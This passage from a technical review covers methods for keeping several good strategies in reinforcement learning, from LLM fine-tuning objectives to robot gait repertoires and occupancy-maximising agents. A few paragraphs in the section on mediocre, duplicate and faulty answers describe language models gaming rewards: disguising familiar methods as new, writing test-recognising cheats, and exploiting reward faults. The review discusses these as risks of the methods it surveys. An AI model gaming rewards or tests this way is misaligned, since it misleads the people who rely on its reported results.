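Those baselines look weak. GX-Chen and colleagues ran REINVENT on tasks with the same names and thresholds and found 1,614 and 5,433 molecules. The number of evaluations can't explain the difference on ALL-AMIDE, because REINVENT needed about 1,400 evaluations to find its first 100 good molecules in GX-Chen and colleagues' runs, but found about one good molecule per 5,000 evaluations in Sinha and colleagues' runs. The molecule results are therefore weaker evidence for inverse probability scaling than the HypoSpace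 results.

### Raising the reward of good but rare answers

GX-Chen and colleagues keep the usual KL penalty and change the rewards so that the penalty's own target becomes uniform over good answers. They call this mode-anchored reward augmentation, or MARA. The designer sets a threshold τ for a good answer. In each batch, the algorithm picks as its anchor z the good answer that the reference model finds most likely. Answers below the threshold keep their reward, and every good answer y gets

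R̄(y) = R(z) + β [ln π₀(z) − ln π₀(y)].

Under a KL penalty, the target probability of an answer is proportional to π₀(y) exp(R̄(y)/β). Substituting the new reward R̄ gives π₀(z) exp(R(z)/β), which is the same for every good answer.

In the example with four proofs, with β = 0.1 and a threshold of 0.8, A is the anchor. The reward for B rises from 0.9 to 1 + 0.1 ln 10, or about 1.23, and the target gives A and B 49.8% each. Most of the rest goes to the incomplete proof C. At β = 0.001, B's new reward would be only 1.0023. That is enough to give A and B equal probability in the target, but noise in training could easily hide such a small difference.

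When Qwen2.5-3B was trained to answer either 1 or 2, it usually collapsed to one answer under an ordinary KL penalty. With MARA, it kept giving both answers, in nearly equal shares by the end of many runs, and learned the required format just as well.

The effect was smaller for creative questions. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on requests from real users and measured how many distinct kinds of answer it gave. The average was 4.01 before training, 3.96 after GRPO, and 4.14 or 4.62 with MARA, depending on the order of the KL penalty. Each average has a standard error of about 0.25, so only the 4.62 stands out. On a measure based on meaning, the answers from both versions of MARA were less varied than the original model's and no more varied than GRPO's, but they scored higher than GRPO's on a reward model not used in training. In molecular design, MARA found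 4% to 12% more good molecules than REINVENT, but they didn't span a wider range of structures.

### Changing the divergence

With right-or-wrong rewards and a small β, the target of training with a KL penalty is already the reference model restricted to valid answers, but Dymetman showed that training can still collapse onto a few of them. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) keeps this target and changes the measure of distance to it.

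Their method estimates what share of the current problem's answers is correct and uses it to compute the target probability p\*(y) of each sampled answer. The reward for an answer is then

min[(p\*(y)/π(y))^(1−α) − 1, 10],

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that the engineer chooses. A wrong answer gets −1 because its target probability is zero. A correct answer that already has its target probability gets 0. Suppose the model gives a correct answer only a hundredth of its target probability. With α = 0.5 its reward is 9, but with α = 0.999 it is 0.005, so the model gains almost nothing by recovering it. Close to 1, the method behaves like ordinary reward training. At 0 it minimises KL(p\* ‖ π), which penalises the model heavily for neglecting anything in the target.

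Kruszewski and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean and tested it on 200 new theorems. With α = 0.25, it had the highest pass@256 of the methods compared and also beat the original model at pass@1. Values of α near 1 gave a pass@1 comparable to GRPO's and lower coverage. GRPO and the version with α = 0.999 made many theorems easy to prove, but failed in all 256 attempts on others that the original model had sometimes solved. With α = 0.25, this happened to only three theorems. GRPO with an unusually strong KL penalty (β = 0.1) did equally well on this measure, so changing the divergence isn't the only way to preserve coverage. They acknowledge that their evidence comes mainly from one model and one task.

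*The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler procedure, a form of rehearsal. Before training, the model attempts each problem eight times. If it nearly always succeeds, the problem goes into a rehearsal set along with a correct answer. Training then rewards the model on the harder problems, with no KL penalty. On the rehearsal set, it penalises the model for making its old answers less likely. One version of this penalty uses KL(π₀ ‖ π), and another uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two.

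The model is an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained to write database queries in SQL. Bird comes from the same source as the training problems, and Spider is a different set of SQL problems. The last column averages six mathematics benchmarks, with 8 to 64 attempts per problem. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Bird, one attempt | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, one attempt | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics, several attempts |
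|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| Ordinary KL penalty | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Rehearsal, KL(π₀ ‖ π) | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| Rehearsal, Jensen–Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

On Bird, rehearsal with KL(π₀ ‖ π) did about as well as the ordinary penalty, but it did better on less familiar problems. It kept the model's mathematical ability intact, even though the rehearsal set contained only SQL. This is evidence that rehearsal reduces forgetting, but it doesn't show that the model can switch methods when one fails. The rehearsal answers are all correct, so some of the benefit may come from practice on good examples rather than from the order of the arguments in the divergence.

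When Li and colleagues rehearsed more, using every training problem for both reward and rehearsal, pass@16 on Bird rose to 76.6%, higher than before training, but accuracy with one attempt fell to 57.4%, below GRPO's.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Mode Collapse* that FlowRL still tends to collapse because it minimises KL(π ‖ target). Their method, distribution-matching policy optimisation (DMPO), tries to approximate KL(target ‖ π) instead, comparing distributions only within each group of sampled answers. Within a group, the target share of answer i is proportional to exp(rᵢ/α), where α is now a temperature. The model's share is proportional to the exponential of the answer's average log-probability per token. DMPO adds the squared differences between these shares to GRPO's objective.

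The main tests of DMPO used optimisation problems with many acceptable solutions but few near the optimum, such as planning short routes. DMPO scored 43.9% for solution quality on text problems, against GRPO's 40.1%, and 43.1% on picture problems, against GRPO's 38.4%. On mathematics the gain was 2.0%. These results show that DMPO found better solutions, but not necessarily that it found more kinds of solution.

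Averaging over tokens also weakens the link between the model's share for an answer and its probability of producing that answer. If two answers of 1,000 tokens have average log-probabilities of −0.3 and −0.4 per token, DMPO treats the first as 1.1 times as likely as the second, but the model is e¹⁰⁰ times as likely to write it. Li and colleagues state that when the shares match exactly, the model samples answers in proportion to exp(r/α), but this doesn't follow if the model's share is calculated from a per-token average.

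All these methods learn from noisy samples. Huang and colleagues point out that noise does lasting damage when the target depends on the current model, because each update starts from a target that has already drifted. They propose a KL penalty that applies only to the distribution among correct answers. This preserves the balance between solution methods and interferes less with training the model to be correct more often.

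### Mediocre, duplicate and faulty answers

Sampling in proportion to reward works poorly when mediocre outcomes are numerous. Suppose a task has 10 excellent solutions worth 1 each and 10,000 poor ones worth 0.1 each. The poor ones have a combined reward of 1,000, so an agent that samples exactly in proportion to reward picks an excellent solution only 1% of the time. Raising every reward to the fourth power before training increases this to 91%. But it also makes a solution worth 0.8 only 41% as likely to be picked as one worth 1, down from 80%, which brings back some of the pressure to narrow.

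The grids that Sinha and colleagues used have this problem. On a fine grid with coordinates from −1 to 1, their reward formula puts about 34% of the target on the peaks in two dimensions but only about 3% in four. In four dimensions, about 70% of the target lies on cells with the lowest reward, so matching it perfectly would be a poor way to find good solutions.

Another difficulty is deciding when two answers are the same. HypoSpace compares graphs and structures exactly, but there is no such simple test for mathematical solutions. If IPS-GRPO counts each text as its own outcome, the scaling cancels because nearly all the texts in a group are different. It also cancels if the algorithm counts final answers, because all the correct solutions to a problem then fall into one outcome. To protect a rare method, the algorithm has to group solutions by method, which requires a judge. A model could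 then earn more reward by making a familiar method look new.

MARA avoids counting, but its target is uniform over texts, not methods, so a method that the model can word in a million ways gets a million times the probability of one with a single wording. MARA also gives a bonus for unlikely wording. At β = 0.01, a correct answer whose log-probability under the reference model is 300 lower than the anchor's gets an extra reward of 3, three times the reward for being correct. Long answers usually have lower log-probabilities, so the rule can favour padding.

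A spread of answers can also make mistakes in the reward more harmful. Suppose a set of tests accepts five genuine programs and 20 cheats that merely recognise the test inputs. A policy that matches the uniform or the reward-proportional target produces cheats 80% of the time. Ordinary training might settle on a single program, so that the policy cheats either always or never. The restricted reference is safer if the original model seldom cheats. If that model writes genuine programs 1,000 times as often as cheats in total, cheats make up only about 0.1% of the target.

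Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that preserving variety can also keep undesirable outcomes that the reward fails to penalise. *SAGE* (2026) reviews attempts to weaken or replace the usual KL penalty and reports that they can raise pass@k, but often lower pass@1 or lead models to exploit faults in the reward.

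## Keeping several near-optimal strategies

A model that samples from a spread of good answers will sometimes produce its second-best one, but a failure with the first does nothing to prompt it. An agent can switch deliberately if it holds its strategies under separate labels, because it can then try one, see how it does and move on to another. The usual way to train such a repertoire is to ask for n policies that differ as much as possible while each stays close to the best return:

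maximise D(π₁, …, πₙ) subject to J(πᵢ) ≥ J\* − ε for every i.

Here J(π) is a policy's expected return in training, J\* is the highest possible return, D measures how different the policies are, and ε is the margin below J\* that the designer will accept. In the forest, route A returns −10 and route B −11, so a margin of 1 allows both routes and a margin of ½ allows only A. In ordinary use the agent can run its best policy, so it loses little by keeping the others until it needs them.

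### How SMERL trains a repertoire

Kumar and colleagues call their version structured maximum entropy reinforcement learning, or SMERL. They first train an ordinary soft actor-critic agent and use its return as an estimate of J\*. Then they train a single network that receives a label z along with the state. The algorithm draws z at random at the start of each episode and keeps it fixed until the end, so a network with five labels contains five policies. (Researchers call z a latent variable, because nothing in the environment corresponds to it.)

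A second network, the discriminator, sees a state and estimates which label the agent was following. Write q(z | s) for the probability it gives to the correct label and p(z) for the chance of drawing that label. At each step the agent receives its ordinary reward r plus a bonus,

α [ln q(z | s) − ln p(z)],

but it gets the bonus only if the policy's return is within ε of J\*.

With five equally likely labels, the bracket is zero if the discriminator can't distinguish the policies and gives each label a probability of 0.2. If it gives the correct label a probability of 1, the bracket is ln 5, about 1.6. If it gives the correct label a probability below 0.2, the bracket is negative. Each policy therefore gains by visiting states that the other four avoid.

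In their main experiments, Kumar and colleagues set α to 10 and ε to a tenth of the reference return. On one task, a good policy's ordinary reward averages about −0.15 per step while the bonus can reach 16, so the cutoff is almost the only thing that keeps the policies doing the task.

After the environment changes, the agent runs each policy for one episode and keeps the one with the highest return. In the forest with a margin of 1, it would try A once and then keep to B, like the agent with a repertoire in the first section.

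### Which shifts the guarantee covers

Let M be the training environment and M′ a changed one with the same states and actions. The guarantee covers M′ if two conditions hold:

1. The best policy for M′ has a return in M that is within ε of J\*.
2. That policy produces the same distribution of trajectories in M and in M′.

Kumar and colleagues prove that the deterministic policies within the margin include the best policy for every such M′, and that each of these policies is best in some such M′. An agent that keeps all of them therefore has the best policy for every covered shift, and dropping any one would leave it without the best policy for at least one shift.

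The fallen tree meets both conditions if ε is at least 1. With A blocked, the best policy is to take B from the start. B was one step worse than A in training, and it still leads along the same squares. But the theorem about entropy bonuses doesn't cover the fallen tree.

Now suppose a flood closes both A and B, and a third route, C, takes 15 steps. Route C was five steps worse than A in training, so a repertoire with a margin of 1 would not include it. The second condition can fail on its own. If ice on B makes the agent slip on one step in ten, B may still be the best route, but its trajectories have changed, so the guarantee no longer applies, even though a repertoire that contains B would still help.

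Kumar and colleagues say that the small disturbances in their experiments meet both conditions. The second can hold only approximately for some of these disturbances, because a push on a joint changes how a robot moves under almost any policy.

The proof that SMERL's objective produces a complete repertoire also assumes deterministic dynamics and at least as many labels as there are near-optimal policies. There can be very many such policies. If a path has ten forks and the worse turn at each adds a tenth of a step, all 1,024 combinations are within one step of the best. A network with five labels can hold only five of them, and an agent that held them all would need up to 1,024 trials to find the right one.

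### Obstacles, pushes and failed motors

The tests used three simulated robots. A "half-cheetah" had to run to a goal, while a walker and a hopper had to move at a target speed. After training, Kumar and colleagues put an obstacle in the way, pushed on a joint for five time steps, or cut power to some of the motors for up to 100 steps. They trained each method three times.

In all nine combinations of robot and disturbance, SMERL did at least as well as soft actor-critic, and its return fell more slowly as the disturbance grew. Under the largest disturbances, every method failed most of the tests. Applying the diversity bonus regardless of return gave results similar to or worse than SMERL's, except when the walker lost motors and, to some degree, when it met an obstacle. Five soft actor-critic policies trained without a diversity bonus also beat a single policy in eight of the nine combinations,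 so part of SMERL's advantage comes from having five policies to choose from.

The returns of the individual policies show when switching helps. This table comes from one training run with the half-cheetah. Returns closer to zero are better.

| Force of the push | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Policy 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −86 | −87 | −133 | −77 | −72 |
| 100 | −89 | −93 | −88 | −108 | −84 |
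| 300 | −223 | −357 | −398 | −1,239 | −424 |
| 500 | −869 | −528 | −284 | −1,196 | −670 |
| 700 | −1,047 | −952 | −770 | −1,759 | −914 |
| 900 | −1,249 | −1,238 | −1,425 | −1,264 | −1,283 |

At a force of 500, an agent that kept policy 5, the best without a push, would score −670, while one that switched to policy 3 would score −284. This fits all four premises that link narrowness to brittleness. Policy 3 had the worst return without a push, far more than 10% below the best, so strictly enforcing a 10% margin might have excluded the policy the robot later needed. At a force of 900, all five policies do badly, so keeping several does not help.

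In the same run, policy 5 was the best at every obstacle height, so there was no reason to switch. With the highest obstacle in the table it scored −69, slightly better than with no obstacle. Kumar and colleagues had chosen α and ε by how well the half-cheetah got past one of the obstacles, so the obstacle tests weren't entirely new to the method.

### Measuring how different two policies are

SMERL's bonus depends on whether the discriminator can tell policies apart, however small the difference. Five gaits that differ by a centimetre could earn the full bonus and all fail at the same obstacle. Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO*, use a distance instead. They describe each state and action by a list of features φ, such as the positions and velocities of the joints, and each policy i by the average of those features, ψᵢ. If j is the policy closest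 to i, the diversity reward is

φ(s, a) · (ψᵢ − ψⱼ).

Suppose the two features are the shares of weight on the left and right legs. Policy i averages 0.7 and 0.3, and its nearest neighbour averages 0.5 and 0.5. The difference is (0.2, −0.2), so policy i earns 0.2 when it stands on its left leg and loses 0.2 when it stands on its right. This reward pushes it to favour its left leg more, which moves it further from its neighbour.

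DOMiNO trains one policy on the task reward alone and requires the others to reach a set fraction of its return, such as 90%. When a policy falls below that level, DOMiNO gradually puts more weight on the task, and otherwise it puts more on diversity. SMERL's switch could produce equally good sets of policies, but only with careful tuning. The bonus weight that worked best for ten policies gave no diversity when the number of policies changed.

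To test adaptation, Zahavy and colleagues changed the bodies and dynamics of simulated walkers, ran each of ten policies for ten episodes, and evaluated the best one. Under small changes, the chosen policy matched a single policy trained only for reward, and under large ones it scored 1.5 to 2 times as much. That ratio includes the benefit of picking the best of ten policies after 100 trial episodes, which was not possible with the single policy.

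*Adaptable Agent Populations via a Generative Model of Policies* (Derek and Isola, 2021) introduces ADAP, which replaces the short list of labels with a continuous space. One model turns any point in the space into a policy. After a change, the population adapts by selecting points whose policies do well, without further training the model.

All these methods can reinforce an alternative only after the agent has found it. *Trajectory First* (Braun, Auddy and Toussaint, 2025) shows that this is a serious problem for robots that handle objects, because a new strategy often requires touching the object in a different place or order, which small random variations rarely produce. In the paper's tests, DOMiNO's policies often converged on a few strategies despite the diversity reward.

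To remedy this, they first search for a varied set of successful whole movements, each a smooth curve with a few adjustable points. They then train policies that respond to what happens, drawing half of each training batch from the best of those movements. On four tasks (steering a rod through a maze, pushing a cube, pressing a button and flipping a cube), the resulting policies were more varied than those from rival methods given the same number of simulated steps, and performed about as well.

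### A walking robot with a map of gaits

The best-known test of a repertoire on a physical robot predates all of these methods. In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) gave a six-legged robot about 13,000 gaits, then damaged the robot and let it search them.

They built the collection in simulation with an algorithm called MAP-Elites. The designer chooses the ways in which behaviours may differ, in this case the share of time that each of the six feet spends on the ground. Dividing each share into five levels gives a grid of 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. The algorithm fills the grid as follows:

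1. It simulates 400 random gaits, each defined by 36 numbers, and places each in the cell that matches its use of the feet.
2. It copies a random gait from the grid and gives each of the 36 numbers a 5% chance of changing.
3. It simulates the copy for five seconds and finds its cell. If the cell is empty or holds a slower gait, the copy takes the place.
4. It repeats the second and third steps, up to 40 million simulations in all.

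This took two weeks on a 16-core computer and amounts to about six years of simulated walking. The search can find unusual gaits. One cell of the grid is for gaits in which no foot ever touches the ground, and according to LORIA's *Press material for "Robots that can adapt like animals" (Nature cover)*, the simulated robot filled it by flipping onto its back and crawling on its elbows.

MAP-Elites has no margin ε. It keeps the fastest gait of each type, however slow it is. In a test with 20 million simulations, the gaits averaged 0.22 m/s and the fastest reached 0.40 m/s, so the average gait was far outside a 10% margin.

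After damage, the robot doesn't diagnose what is wrong. It tries the gait with the highest predicted speed and measures how fast it actually walks, then corrects its predictions for similar gaits. After one test of gait g, and ignoring a tiny allowance for noise, the new prediction for gait x is

μ(x) = P(x) + k(x, g) [measured speed of g − P(g)],

where P is the speed in simulation and k falls from 1 for identical gaits towards 0 for very different ones. Suppose g should reach 0.30 m/s but manages only 0.05. A gait with P = 0.28 and k = 0.5 then drops to about 0.155, while a gait that uses the legs quite differently keeps its prediction and becomes the next candidate. The robot stops when its best measured speed is at least 90% of the highest remaining prediction.

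Cully and colleagues ran 40 trials of this procedure in each of six conditions. The table compares the median speeds, in metres per second, with those of a standard hand-designed gait.

| Condition | Hand-designed gait | Gait found by the search |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
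| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

In the four conditions with unrepaired damage, the search typically took 66 seconds and eight attempts. The hand-designed gait is a weak baseline, though, because it cannot adapt. A better control comes from simulations in which Cully and colleagues removed each leg in turn and left out parts of the method. The figures are again median speeds.

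| Method | After 17 attempts | After 150 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Random choices from the map | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Same kind of search in the map, without its speed predictions | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Policy gradient in the map | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Same kind of search without a map | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Policy gradient without a map | 0.02 | 0.06 |

Most of the benefit comes from having the map. Picking gaits from the map at random reached four-fifths of the full method's speed after 17 attempts, while a sophisticated search without the map found no usable gait.

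The same approach let a robotic arm with eight joints put a ball in a bin after 14 kinds of damage. The paper reports that the arm succeeded in every run for 12 of them, but in only 60% and 80% of runs for the other two. The movements it needed in those two cases weren't in the map, which described each movement only by where the hand ended up and kept one way of reaching each place. The failed runs contradict LORIA's press material, which says that the arm always succeeded.

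### Recovery tests from 2025 and 2026

Later work tries to do without the simulator and the hand-picked description of behaviour. In *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues (2025) trained a physical four-legged robot for five hours with URSA, a method that extends *Quality-Diversity Actor-Critic* (2024). The robot learns a model of its own dynamics and practises in that model. A second network compresses the robot's posture into two numbers, and URSA stores 4,096 points in this two-dimensional space, spread as widely as possible. A single policy is trained to move the robot as fast as possible while keeping its average posture close to any given point. After damage, the robot searches the resulting skills as Cully and colleagues had proposed.

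URSA was compared with baselines that included DayDreamer, which learns a single skill, and, in simulation only, DOMiNiC, which learns eight skills that must all be near-optimal. URSA did best on five of nine kinds of simulated damage and three of five kinds of real damage. The real-world results come from two training runs. URSA also walked better than DayDreamer before any damage, so its lead after damage may partly reflect better training in general.

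When a whole leg failed in simulation, DOMiNiC's eight near-optimal skills did better than URSA's much wider range, even though severe damage might be expected to favour unusual gaits. Grillotti and colleagues suggest that many of URSA's skills rely on the same legs because one network produces them all. URSA's thousands of skills may therefore include fewer useful alternatives than eight skills that don't share a weak point.

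Short trials can also mislead. In *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage*, Kim (2026) points out that a gait may work for a second and then deteriorate, and that each trial leaves the robot in a new position from which the next has to start. Kim's method first simulates each candidate gait for 12 seconds under various kinds of damage and learns to predict how well gaits hold up. After new damage, the robot makes trials of 0.75 to 1.5 seconds and ranks gaits by estimates that subtract a penalty for uncertainty.

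Kim tested this on a simulated six-legged robot in 108 tasks where a leg came off, broke or locked. Each final gait received a score from 0 to 1 for speed, straightness, energy use and stability. The new method scored 0.106 higher on average than a search modelled on Cully and colleagues', and 0.086 higher than a robot that kept its old gait. The Cully-style search therefore scored about 0.02 lower than not adapting at all, and it ended with a nearly useless gait about ten percentage points more often. Kim's version of that search does not reproduce the original, and it chose among only 24 gaits, all variations on one. Still, the result shows that access to alternatives can make an agent worse off if its trials are too short to rank them.

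### Opponents, partners and team-mates

In games, a margin on return can exclude the strategy an agent will need. In the stag hunt described earlier, a player whose usual partner hunts stags would lose a quarter of the reward by hunting hares. A 10% margin would therefore rule out hunting hares, which is the only safe choice with a partner who hunts them. Tang and colleagues' reward randomisation has no such margin, so an agent trained that way can learn a reply that would do poorly with its usual partner.

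A team can also spread several strategies across its members, with each playing a different part. Many training methods give all members the same policy, which speeds up learning but makes them act alike in the same situation. *The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok, 2024) compared such teams with teams whose members could have different policies.

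In one simulated task, a large and a small agent, joined by a rod, had to pass through two gaps in a wall. After 100 rounds of training, one gap became too narrow for the large agent, and success fell to about half in both the diverse and the uniform team. Over the next 600 rounds, the diverse team learned to send the large agent through the wide gap, but the uniform team did not. Both recovered once the narrow gap widened again. When it narrowed a second time, 200 rounds later, only the uniform team's success fell.

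Diversity therefore didn't protect the team from the first disruption, and learning to cope took 36 million simulated time steps. In the experiment, the team did keep a skill it had stopped needing, which matters because ordinary reward training can erase unused alternatives. Bettini and colleagues tested whether the skill lasted over a fairly short interval, using a second disruption identical to the first.

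In the football experiments, a diverse team of five and a uniform one both learned to beat a scripted opponent almost every time. The two teams then played each other for the first time, and the diverse team won 50.6% of 10,000 matches. But in the five-a-side version with kicking, teammates with no limit on their diversity came to behave so differently that they failed to learn the game.

### What a repertoire costs

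The extra training can be modest. SMERL used the same number of simulated steps as soft actor-critic, not counting the run that estimates the best return. MAP-Elites needs far more simulation, but only once for each robot design.

Deciding which differences between strategies to preserve is harder to plan for, because a designer may not know what will break. Cully and colleagues found that the walking robot recovered about as well when they picked six descriptors at random from a list of 63, which suggests that the choice isn't always critical. But the arm's failures came from a description that left out how the arm was bent. Grillotti and colleagues expect that if URSA's inputs left out the rear joints, the robot would use its rear legs in less varied ways and recover less well when one of them broke.

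The biggest drawback of keeping several strategies may be the trials needed after the shift. SMERL needed five, Cully and colleagues' robot needed about eight, and the DOMiNO test used 100 episodes. If each trial has a 5% chance of a fall that the robot can't recover from, the chance of such a fall over eight trials is 34%. Training can exclude behaviour that is unsafe for an intact robot, as URSA does, but a gait that was safe on six legs may tip the robot over on five. Kim's cautious estimates address part of this problem but don't formally guarantee safety.

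### Training on varied conditions instead

The main alternative is to vary the training environment, for example by changing friction, masses or obstacles between episodes. An agent trained this way may need no trials after the shift, because it has already trained in similar conditions. Kumar and colleagues object that somebody has to specify the variations, and that varying the real world may be impossible. A repertoire of strategies doesn't require a list of possible disturbances, but it does require a limit on how far each strategy may fall short of the best return, and a way to measure how much the strategies differ.

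They compared SMERL with one method of this kind, robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), in which a second agent learns to push the robot's body and feet during training. RARL handled pushes and motor failures better than a single soft actor-critic policy, but did worse with obstacles, which its adversary couldn't create. SMERL was more consistently robust across the tests. RARL learned more slowly, so it was given five times as many training steps. However, SMERL could try five policies in the changed environment before its evaluation, while RARL had only one.

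Kim's experiment mixes the two approaches. The successful method chose from a repertoire, but it had also learned how gaits hold up from 81 simulated damage conditions. Kim later tested it with damage to different legs. The weaker search had data only on how each gait performed on an intact robot. In Kim's ablations (tests that remove one part of the method at a time), the cautious estimates had the clearest benefit, so the experiment doesn't show how much training on simulated damage helped.

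Each approach has an advantage in the forest, so a designer might want both. An agent that trained with occasional fallen trees can learn to turn back as soon as it meets one. The SMERL agent keeps pushing until the episode ends, because it doesn't judge a strategy before then. But if training didn't include the obstacle, the first agent may not recognise it as a reason to turn back, while the SMERL agent will still abandon A after one bad trip.

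## Making variability itself the goal

The methods described so far keep a task reward and try to preserve variety alongside it. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues replace the reward with a maximum occupancy principle, under which an agent acts to keep its future actions, and the states they lead to, as varied as possible. The agent looks for food and avoids danger only because dying would leave it with no further choices.

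### The objective and its best policy

At each step the agent receives an internal payment that is larger the less likely its action was and the less likely the resulting state was:

−w_A ln π(a | s) − w_S ln p(s′ | s, a),

where w_A and w_S are the weights on actions and states. On average these payments are entropies, so the value of a state is

V(s) = E Σₜ γᵗ [w_A H(A | sₜ) + w_S H(S′ | sₜ, aₜ)].

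The first entropy measures how open the agent's choice is, and the second how unpredictable the result of that choice is.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that the reward must be a logarithm of an event's probability if it is to change smoothly with that probability, be larger for rarer events and add up along a path. The probability of a two-step path is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the reward has to turn products into sums, as the logarithm does.

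The best policy is

π\*(a | s) = exp{[w_S H(S′ | s, a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) V\*(s′)] / w_A} / Z(s),

where Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1 and V\*(s) = w_A ln Z(s). This solution is unique. The payment depends on the policy itself, so the theorem that some deterministic policy is always optimal doesn't apply, and the best policy gives every available action some probability.

Suppose two doors lead to equally good futures, but one always opens onto the same room and the other opens onto one of two rooms at random. With w_A and w_S both at 1, the agent takes the unpredictable door twice as often as the other, but with w_S = 0 it takes each door half the time. Most of the experiments use w_S = 0, where the size of w_A doesn't matter because it multiplies every value equally.

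In this model a dead agent can only do nothing, so its entropy is zero at every later step. Death therefore has a value of zero, while any state with choices ahead has a positive value, and the designer doesn't need to add a penalty for dying. For an agent that always has nine safe moves, with γ = 0.99 and w_A = 1, staying alive has a value of ln 9 / 0.01, or about 220. The formula for the best policy then makes a move with a 1% chance of death about a ninth as likely as a safe one, and a move with a 5% chance about 50,000 times less likely. The agent can therefore act randomly in the open and almost deterministically next to a cliff.

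### Four rooms, a cat, a pole and a quadruped

In the four-room grid described in the first section, the reward-seeking agent earned a reward of 1 for each step it stayed alive, plus a tiny amount for food. To make the comparison fair, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues had it choose at random on 45% of steps, the most it could manage without dying sooner than the occupancy agent. Even so, only the occupancy agent visited every square, though not when each meal supplied little energy.

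In the version with a noisy room, occupancy agents with a larger w_S spent more time in that room. Agents that looked further ahead spent less time there, because they couldn't reliably reach food from it.

Another experiment put a mouse in a small arena with a cat. The arena had food in one corner, a home that the cat couldn't enter, and an obstacle with a gap above it and a gap below. The cat moved partly at random but mostly towards the mouse. The occupancy mouse often approached the cat and then ran round the obstacle with the cat behind it, which left the food unguarded. About half of its circuits were clockwise, compared with up to 90% for a reward-seeking mouse whose randomness was again set so that its average lifetime matched the occupancy mouse's.

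The reward-seeking mouse acted at random on about 6% of steps, but this didn't give it a second strategy, because each random move was independent of the next. With nine moves available, it made each move other than its favourite about once in 150 steps. If setting off anticlockwise took three such moves in a row, the mouse would manage it about once in 3.4 million tries. Otherwise its policy returned it to the usual circuit. The occupancy mouse could start in either direction and keep going, because both directions left it with similar future options.

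The reward-seeking mouse was also as likely to make a random move beside the cat as in a safe corner. This probably explains why it could tolerate so much less randomness than the agent in the four rooms. The occupancy mouse varied its behaviour where that was safe and ran straight from the cat when it had energy to spare. When it was close to starving, it risked being caught.

The third environment was a cart with a pole hinged on top. An episode ended if the pole tilted by more than 36 degrees or the cart reached the end of its track. An agent rewarded for survival kept the pole nearly upright, and adding random actions barely changed this. The occupancy agent swung the pole from side to side across much of the permitted range.

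These three problems are small enough to solve numerically. For a simulated four-legged robot, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues instead trained a neural network using soft actor-critic with every reward set to zero. An episode ended if the robot fell over or jumped too high. The robot learned to stand, walk, jump and spin, and travelled further than one rewarded for survival, which spent long periods hardly moving. In another version, the robot also had to eat. When it started far from the food, it walked directly there, then wandered after eating.

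Matching the agents' lifetimes makes it possible to compare their variety, but it hides how much lifetime an agent may lose by varying its behaviour. If an agent is rewarded only for staying alive, the best policy without added randomness maximises discounted lifetime, so no other policy, including the occupancy agent's, can do better on that measure. The experiments therefore show that the occupancy agent gets more variety for a given lifetime, but not that variety helps it live longer in the world it was designed for.

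### Which actions count

Suppose a designer rewards the agent for staying close to a default policy that chooses evenly among the available actions, with closeness measured by the KL divergence. The reward per step is then the H − ln n from the first section, and its maximum is zero whether the agent has nine actions or only one. A dead agent therefore gets as much reward as a living one can, so the best policy is a random walk that ignores danger. In the four rooms, this agent died very quickly.

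The table shows the highest possible payment per step under three rules, with w_A = 1 and w_S = 0.

| Available actions | Absolute entropy | KL to an even choice among available actions | KL to an even choice among nine actions everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0 | −1.5 |
| 1 (dead) | 0 | 0 | −2.2 |

In the last column, the agent again prefers states with many actions, because the default policy includes all nine actions even in states where most of them are impossible. This objective differs from absolute entropy by a constant, so the best policy is the same. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues think such a default is hard to justify, since it gives probability to actions the agent can't take.

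The first column depends on how the designer lists the actions. If a program lists each of nine moves twice in one room, the highest reward there rises from ln 9 to ln 18, so the agent will prefer that room even though it can't do anything new in it. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues removed one such effect by giving the agent nine actions in every living state, including squares next to a wall, and its behaviour changed.

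The survival instinct also depends on the list of actions. Suppose a dead agent still has nine actions, none of which has any effect. If only action entropy counts, it earns as much reward as a living agent with nine safe moves, so the living agent has no reason to stay alive. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, makes a related objection from physics. Real death breaks down the boundary between an organism and its surroundings and leads to a state of higher entropy, so an agent that simply maximised entropy ought to find death attractive. In Kiefer's view, the designer supplies the constraint that keeps the agent alive by dividing the world into an agent with actions and an environment with states.

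With continuous actions, even the units matter. If a motor command can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, spreading it evenly gives an entropy of ln 2, or about 0.7. Rescaling the commands to lie between −0.1 and 0.1 changes the entropy to ln 0.2, or about −1.6. Every step alive then counts as a loss, so ending the episode, which has a value of zero, is better than continuing. The quadruped learned to stay up, so its scale evidently avoided this problem, but the principle doesn't determine which scale to use.

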